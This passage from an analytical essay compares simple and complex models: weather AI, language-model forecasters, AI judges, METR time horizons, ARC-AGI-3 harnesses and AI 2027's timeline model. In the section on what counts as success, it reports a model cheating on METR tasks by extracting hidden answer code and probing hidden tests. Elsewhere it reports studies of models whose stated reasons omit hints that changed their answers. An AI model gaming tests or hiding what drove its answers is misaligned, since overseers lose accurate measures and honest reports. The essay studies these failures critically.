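Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the rule's success to its low variance. The rule also drew on the managers' experience, which may have covered many more than 40 weeks.

More data don't help much if the pattern they reveal stops holding. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, calculate when a simpler model survives a change better. They consider a linear model and a flexible one that share the same straight-line part, while the flexible model adds a correction for curves and interactions. They write the correction that was right in the old conditions as gₛ and the one that is right in the new conditions as gₜ. The linear model has the smaller squared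 error in the new conditions if

average(gₛ × gₜ) ÷ average(gₛ²) < ½.

The flexible model is worth using only if at least half of its correction carries over to the new setting. Suppose a flexible model of hospital admissions adds ten patients in cold weeks and a linear model adds none. If the right addition at another hospital is four, the flexible model is off by six and the linear one by four. If the right addition is seven, the flexible model is off by three and the linear one by seven. This rule assumes that both models were estimated perfectly, so with limited data the flexible one may need to carry over more than half of its correction. It also assumes that the straight-line part stays the same, and using a linear model does not protect against changes in that part.

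Stable conditions also make it easier to choose a method for each series. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) found in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* that choosing methods individually worked best for series with trends or seasonal patterns, and where the same methods kept doing well over time. Weather forecasters can rely on physical laws that don't change. *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first season of a competition to forecast weather several weeks ahead, in which the most skilful entries used machine learning to correct the output of physical models.

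A company can count its observations and estimate how noisy they are, but predicting whether a pattern will last is much harder. Lin and colleagues warn that the usual test on a random sample of held-out cases won't show whether it lasts, because those cases come from the same hospital and years as the training data. A forecaster has to test the flexible model on data from a later period or a different place to find out how much of its correction carries over.

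## How much accuracy do opaque AI forecasters now add?

Opaque AI systems now do well at forecasting both the weather and events such as elections, wars and court rulings, but how much accuracy they add depends on what researchers compare them with and which errors they count. Weather forecasters have decades of observations to learn from and new outcomes to check every few hours, while people who forecast elections, wars and court rulings have far fewer of both.

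### Stepping the atmosphere forward

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the date being forecast.

In February 2025 ECMWF put a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation alongside its physics-based model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIFS forecasts without solving the equations of atmospheric physics. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, including temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels, and outputs the state six hours from now. That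 output becomes an input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

ECMWF's engineers trained the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. They first adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared error between its six-hour forecasts and ERA5. They then had it forecast up to three days ahead from its own output, so that it learned to limit the errors that build up from step to step.

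Nothing in this training prevents the model from predicting impossible weather. An earlier version often predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes predicted more rain from convection (rising warm air) than total rain. The engineers added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total, and rainfall forecasts improved substantially.

*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that ECMWF's AI models typically have errors 5–15% lower than its physical models several days ahead. For rain, the improvement was about 10%, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of warning. By comparison, a 2024 upgrade to the IFS, ECMWF's physical forecasting system, improved scores outside the tropics by several percent, the physical ensemble's largest single upper-air gain since 2011.

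The network still depends on the physical system for the starting conditions of every forecast. In 2025 this caused what ECMWF staff called "rain pox", blobs of rain on the map far from any real weather system. Slides from ECMWF (2026) trace the blobs to a false relationship the network had learned. Rain wets the soil, but the network had also learned to predict rain from wet soil, so the blobs appeared when an IFS upgrade changed the soil-moisture values. The engineers corrected the values and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture. The asthma rule came from a similar misreading of a real correlation, but anyone who looked at a map could see rain pox.

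A later IFS upgrade caused a more ordinary distribution shift. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the upgrade raised the old network's surface temperature errors by up to 20%, enough to cancel its usual advantage. Retraining on a few months of data from the upgraded system removed the problem, except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

### Record-breaking weather

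A model with the lowest average error can still do badly on the days that matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for places where the weather in 2020 broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce thousands of heat records at neighbouring points.

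In one comparison, three AI models mostly had smaller errors over all cases than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

Much of this could follow from how developers train the networks. Suppose July afternoons in a town average 30°C with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and a physical model's forecasts are right on average with a typical error of 2 degrees. A network with the same information that minimises squared error will learn to move every forecast a fifth of the way back towards 30°C, because 4² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.8. The mean squared errors are then:

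| | Physical model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Days that reach 40°C | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Days that reach 42°C | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The network is 20% better overall, because many forecasts of extreme heat turn out too high and the adjustment reduces those errors. But its forecasts average only 38°C on days that reach 40°C, which are too rare to affect the overall score much. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would fall further short as the selected records became more extreme. Larger errors on more extreme records therefore don't prove that AI models cannot forecast weather beyond their training data.

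Scoring only the days when a record fell also hides false alarms. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one. Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases in which a model had *forecast* a record, and HRES still did better. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found a less one-sided result when they counted both kinds of error for 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, their rates work out as follows:

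| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. On these figures, a warning service should prefer HRES if a missed record costs it more than about 3.4 times as much as a false alarm.

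Choosing a scoring rule implicitly involves the same kind of choice. HRES generally wins under the rule that considers only observed records, while the AI models win at longer lead times under a rule that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's somewhat behind. The models differed mainly in how often they predicted a record, which users can partly correct by changing the temperature at which they issue a warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way and found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

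### Forecasting probabilities instead

Forecasters can avoid part of this dispute by giving probabilities. An ensemble is a set of several dozen slightly different forecasts, and the share that exceed a record gives the probability of breaking it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022.

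They also tested a much simpler competitor, which corrects the physical ensemble separately for each location and lead time:

corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean + seasonal adjustment

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

This takes six coefficients, including two for the seasonal adjustment, which the researchers estimated from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The table shows how much each method improves on the uncorrected IFS three days ahead. The first column uses a score that in effect applies the Brier score at every possible temperature, and the second uses the Brier score for whether a heat record would be broken.

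| Method | All temperatures | Heat records |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% |
| IFS with correction | 14% | 14% |

A correction with six coefficients therefore achieved more than half of the better network's gain. It helped because the forecasts in the physical IFS ensemble were too close together. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9–16% for the corrected IFS. However, the corrected IFS predicted records about 40% too often, while WeatherNext 2 predicted them at nearly the right rate.

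The size of the gain also depends on which data the researchers treat as the truth. They usually check global forecasts against gridded estimates of the weather, which differ on extremes. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. WeatherNext 2's developers had fine-tuned it on the operational data, and most of its advantage on records disappeared when Wessel and colleagues checked it against ERA5. They then used readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither network had trained directly. WeatherNext 2 also beat the uncorrected IFS on records at these stations, but its advantage three days ahead was 10% instead of 24%.

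Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ERA5 with a score that covers both the chance of a record and its severity. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the IFS by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold, and the results for wind were mixed.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasting heat two days ahead came from cases where no heat record was broken. Avoiding false alarms in those cases is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict record heat. Temperatures far exceeded the old record in only 28 cases, and WeatherNext 2's forecasts for those were 18% worse than the physical ensemble's.

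AI's strengths and weaknesses are clearer in forecasts of tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts for the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. The network behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of them, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. ECMWF reports the same fault in its own network. The AI forecast would help an authority decide which stretch of coast to evacuate, but the authority would need another source to judge how strong the buildings must be.

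### How a language model forecasts an event

To forecast whether two countries will sign a treaty by June, a language model has to rely on what it learned from text in training and what it can look up, because it has no long, regular record of similar treaties to learn from. Developers therefore put the model inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes it through the work in stages.

The program has the model write search queries, collects news articles and data, and keeps summaries of the relevant ones. The model reads these, considers how often similar events have happened, weighs the arguments on each side and gives a probability. Its answers vary from one run to the next, so the program repeats the process, sometimes with models from several companies, and combines the results. If five runs give 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 20%, their average is 9.4% and their median, which a single stray answer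 hardly affects, is 7%.

The last stage is recalibration. Suppose events that a system forecast at 70% happened 78% of the time. Its forecasts are too close to 50%, and the developers can correct this by raising the odds to a power. At 70% the odds are 2.33 to 1, and raising 2.33 to the power of 1.5 gives 3.56, or a probability of 78%. The same formula turns 7% into 2%. A user who reads the model's reasoning may not see this step, although it can change the forecast more than another hour of research would.

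Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the startup FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had set up three subagents (copies of the model working on separate parts of the problem) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it put the chance at 7%.

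Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the British startup Mantic supplies its system with paywalled data, while Preseen, another startup, scores the track records of news pundits to decide which pundits to use. Developers can also rerun a system on old questions with only the information available at the time, and keep the instructions that would have worked best. These backtests are misleading if the system has access to the answers.

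### Against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which poses questions whose answers nobody knows yet and compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). The leading models had already passed the public. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

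Parity here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. If the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, it would take about 400 independent questions for an average gap of 0.02, the size of the one in October 2025, to reach twice its standard error. In practice it would take more, because questions about the same war or election are not independent.

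Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also runs contests that include AI systems. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

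A tournament win is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually lucky as well as good, and an AI system can study every question and update its forecasts while its human rivals sleep. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Preseen came third in the spring cup but missed the top five in the summer cup.

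In betting, however, one of its developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, while FutureSearch, which came fifth in the summer cup, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. Profits depend on bet size as well as forecast accuracy, and the press gives less coverage to gamblers who lost everything.

AI systems that forecast well on ordinary questions may not do as well on the conditional questions officials ask, such as how a policy would change the chance of a recession. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse.

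### Which parts of the system earn the gain?

Researchers can find out what each part contributes by removing it. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues did this on 914 questions from forecasting platforms:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model without news search or extra training | 0.206 |
| With news search | 0.186 |
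| With news search and extra training on good forecasts | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News search produced about three-quarters of the improvement. It is also one of the easier parts to inspect, since anyone can read the articles. The extra training, which changes the model's weights in ways nobody can follow, added much less. These proportions are for 2024 models and may have changed since.

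Newer models appear to make elaborate scaffolds less important. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models trail specialised forecasting systems by only about six months. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to about 0.008 points. An organisation that doesn't urgently need that extra accuracy could wait for the next general model and avoid depending on a startup's proprietary system.

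Simple averages are hard to beat in this field too. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that the median forecast of 12 language models was about as accurate as the median forecast of 925 people, though its 31 questions were too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The method needs no scaffold, and anyone can follow how the individual forecasts produce the final one, even though the models themselves are opaque.

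The price on a busy prediction market is another simple baseline, since it combines the views of many traders. In 2025 Rohan Alur and colleagues reported that their AIA Forecaster, which has most of the parts described above, matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets, it was less accurate than the market price. Combining the two gave better forecasts than the price alone, so the AI system was adding information. Google's flu model was similarly most useful in combination with official figures.

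### Do the written reasons explain the number?

Language models can give reasons for their forecasts, unlike neural networks that forecast the weather. FutureSearch's system, for example, listed four obstacles to halving respiratory infections: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's timetable was tight, people might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly, and the United States does not count colds well enough to confirm a drop.

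All of these are sensible reasons for a low probability, but they don't explain why it was 7%. If each of the four obstacles had an independent 50% chance of being overcome, the result would be about 6%. It would be under 3% at 40% each and 13% at 60%. The same four paragraphs would fit any of these answers. When a program takes the median of several runs and then recalibrates it, no single chain of reasoning produced the final figure.

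The reasons a model gives may also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but they justified this choice with arguments about the subject and almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the question changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

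Written reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. A user can look up the number of cold viruses, or notice that a recent trial is missing. Changing a fact and running the system again is a better test of whether that fact affected the forecast. If the user added that a single vaccine worked against every cold virus and the forecast stayed at 7%, the number of viruses could hardly have been an important reason for it.

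## What does added complexity do to evaluations of AI systems?

In an AI evaluation, a program called a harness gives the model tasks and carries out the actions the model chooses. A person or another model grades the results, and researchers may then use a statistical model to combine the grades into one figure. These layers solve problems, but they also involve choices that can change the result a lot, and people who see only the final figure don't know about those choices.

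### AI judges

A developer can have an AI judge grade an essay or a piece of medical advice by giving it the question, the answer and instructions on what to look for. The judge assigns a score or picks the better of two answers. This saves a lot of human labour, because a developer who changes a model every week can have the judge regrade thousands of answers each time.

Judges became popular partly because they seemed to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats this result as support for using judges to screen answers before people look at them, but not as proof that the judges are reliable in every field.

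AI judges tend to agree less often with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2025), Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues found that dietitians shared an AI judge's overall preference 68% of the time and mental health professionals 64%. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals from dozens of occupations compare pieces of work from their own fields. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement rate with the rate between humans. A coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so the grader scored 16 points above chance, compared with 21 for a second professional.

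*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that high agreement can hide a consistent difference in scores. Suppose an expert scores four answers 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a judge scores them 7, 6, 5 and 4. The two rank the answers identically, but with a pass mark of 6, the expert passes three and the judge passes two.

Judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. Many favour answers in a particular position, usually first or last. If two models are equally good and a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, a developer who always lists the new model first will report that it wins 60% of comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict changes. This removes the advantage but doubles the number of judgements.

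Length bias is harder to correct for. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested as judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. An instruction to penalise length could therefore improve one judge and make another worse. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that assess images as well as text are also sensitive to length, even more than to order.

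Some judges also prefer answers written by themselves or by related models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the usual size of this effect at 10–25%, though *Judging the Judges* found that it varied considerably between models. This bias matters most when a company uses its own model as the judge to show that its next model is better.

One remedy is a panel of judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research showing that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a panel of the best models may gain less than expected. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), on how AI companions use what they remember about people, points out that agreement within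 a panel shows consistency between judges, not that users would share their view.

If a task has a definite answer, using a judge adds error and has little benefit. A program can check whether a number is correct, or whether a model found the password hidden in a hacking exercise, and anyone can repeat the check. But an exact check covers only what its designer thought to test. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the project to use, because of faults such as missing documentation and poor code quality.

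A rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a medical answer told the patient to call an ambulance, falls between the two. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) used criteria written by doctors. When GPT-4.1 judged whether answers met them, it matched doctors' verdicts better than the average doctor did in five of seven subject areas. The rubric still needs a judge, but unlike a single score out of ten, it lets a reader see which criterion an answer failed and dispute it.

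### Measuring capability in hours

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model has a 50% horizon of two hours if METR expects it to complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. One of the measure's creators stressed in a January 2026 post for METR that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for two hours.

METR has to fit a curve to its results to report them in hours of human work, which is more complicated than reporting the percentage of tasks completed. Hours are more useful because people who have never seen the tasks can understand them, and researchers can follow them over many years. A percentage would depend on how hard the tasks happened to be, and it would stop rising once models could do nearly all of them.

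A March post from METR (2026) explains the procedure. The suite has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to over 20 hours, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record.

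The slope matters most for the best models, because they succeed at most of the tasks and METR has few harder ones. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon is 8 hours, but with a slope of 0.6 it is 20 hours. Results on longer tasks would show which slope is right, but only 31 tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates.

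On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting program. The program had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It hardly changed the horizons of some older models, which fall in the middle of the suite, with plenty of both shorter and longer tasks around them.

The same post shows that a strictly better record can produce a shorter horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but when the analyst altered its record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The formula predicts near-perfect success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and the shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

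Other defensible choices changed the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done well on five research-engineering tasks. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce the horizon by 25–40%, though the analyst was very unsure of this. Most of the alternative results fell within METR's published intervals, which often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

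To compare the curves, the analyst removed one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on the removed tasks. A version with a single slope for all models gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information, much as extra coefficients did in the forecasting studies with short records. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon itself may add little to plain accuracy on the tasks. It also points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell.

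### What counts as success?

In June 2026, METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR (2026) reported three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
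|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. That may be too low, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, though it seems fairer. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

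The estimates partly measure different things. An employer who wants honest work would care about the lowest one. A security team might care more about what the model can achieve when it ignores the rules, although exploiting a faulty test is not the same as completing a 270-hour project. All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected cheating and how it worded its instructions, which can make a model more or less likely to cheat.

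METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The most elaborate measurement available therefore contributed little to METR's conclusion, and readers could see this because METR published all three figures. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, the result would have looked like an ordinary measurement close to the one for Opus 4.6.

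### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so it is not simply the share of games won. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

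In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and used OpenAI's method of compressing long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

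| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's performance more than changing its reasoning effort. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the Provider Adapter run cost slightly less.

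OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was losing access to its private reasoning after every move, and to its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable because ChatGPT retains reasoning in this way, so the higher score is closer to what customers get.

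ARC Prize also has a good reason for using a common harness. If each company supplied its own, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from better software around it. However, a common harness puts models that were trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage. A common harness is also easier to inspect. ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra kept in the Standard harness, but it cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, even though that reasoning produced part of the extra 37 points.

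Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a huge gain, so the change of harness explains only the part of the apparent improvement from 62.7% to 99.9%.

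### Forecasting AI progress

Errors in measuring today's systems carry over into forecasts about later ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Its supporting research included a computer model to forecast when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

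The simplest forecast would extend METR's trend. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a forecaster would only need to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would have and find when the trend reaches it. Two of the project's forecasters made that estimate. Nikola Jurkovic put the horizon at 1.5 months of human work, which the trend reaches in 2031, and Eli Lifland put it at 10 years, which the trend reaches in 2035.

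The *AI 2027* model added several layers to this. It started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. The program ran many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, producing a range of dates.

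In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The central objection concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then even infinitely many doublings take only

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T ÷ 0.1 = 10T.

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

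A second method in *AI 2027* was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Titotal found that the code never used the fitted curve. The forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the required score, and Lifland said the curve had "informed" those estimates. A graph the team circulated to illustrate its forecast had not come from the model either.

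*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* concedes some errors and defends the main assumptions. It argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. It also says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable system is at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. That answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 2% or 20%.

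The most consequential error concerned how much AI speeds up research. In the model, research started at 1.1 times normal speed and ended at 8.5 times. For the halfway point, the program took the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to use only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, in this calculation, which gives 0.87, or 1.87 times normal speed. Fixing this line moved the median date back nine months. With all the corrections, Lifland's median for the simpler of the two methods moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

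The forecasters called revisions of this kind normal in a young field, and said that the alternative to modelling was "vibes". Publishing the code let critics find the errors, and the project paid titotal and another critic $500 each. An expert who had just announced "2027" could have made equally bad assumptions, and nobody could have corrected them. But the model also persuaded many people who never read the code, and for them the simulations mainly made personal estimates look more solid.

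The early evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. METR reported in a January post that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. The table compares this growth with the growth that several curves imply. It leaves out any extra speed from AI research, and its last column starts from 15 minutes.

| Curve | Growth in 9 months | Horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (trend since 2019) | 2.4 times | 9 hours |
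| Doubling every 4.5 months | 4.0 times | 64 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 4.3 times | 9,900 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (2024–25 trend) | 5.9 times | 310 hours |

METR's long-run trend was much too slow. A plain exponential at the 2024–25 pace came closest, and it needs only a starting point and a doubling time. But a forecaster in spring 2025 would have had to decide that the latest year or so was a better guide than the previous five, and METR itself thought it was too early to tell. Simple extrapolation therefore also involves a hidden choice, although anyone can understand and change it.

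The table also shows why nine months of data can't confirm the superexponential curve. At nine months, it was almost indistinguishable from steady doubling every 4.5 months, but after three years the two differ by a factor of about 150. Titotal makes the same point with two curves that each have three adjustable numbers and fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicts a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique.

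### Estimating the harm from misuse

Companies usually decide on safeguards by checking whether a model has passed some threshold of capability. That doesn't tell them how much harm people would do with it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the harm directly. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and for each one they multiply four quantities:

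annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data, and assuming that the attacker must succeed at every one. They first estimate the figures for attackers without useful AI, mainly from past incidents, and then estimate how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. The researchers also prompted language models to play the part of experts, which let them produce many more estimates. Finally, a program repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of total damage.

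Small errors grow quickly in a calculation like this. Take an invented attack with six steps, each of which really succeeds 70% of the time:

| | Accurate estimates | Each step put at 80% | Other three quantities also 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 0.7⁶ = 11.8% | 0.8⁶ = 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
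| Annual damage | $24 million | $52 million | $177 million |

An expert could easily say 80% when the truth was 70%, or overestimate the number of attackers by half. Together, these errors make the total 7.5 times too high.

Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. If each of the nine numbers in this example is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.2. If all nine are too high by a factor of 1.3, the total will be more than ten times too high. The accuracy of the total therefore depends heavily on whether the estimates come from people with different information or from one source with a consistent bias. Several simulated experts based on the same language model are likely to share its mistakes.

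The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, and multiplying that across six steps still gives 11.8%. The real success rate is 27%, because the skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step. The Reactor Safety Study made a similar error in its analysis of control rods. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling attackers of different ability separately, but attackers within one class can still vary.

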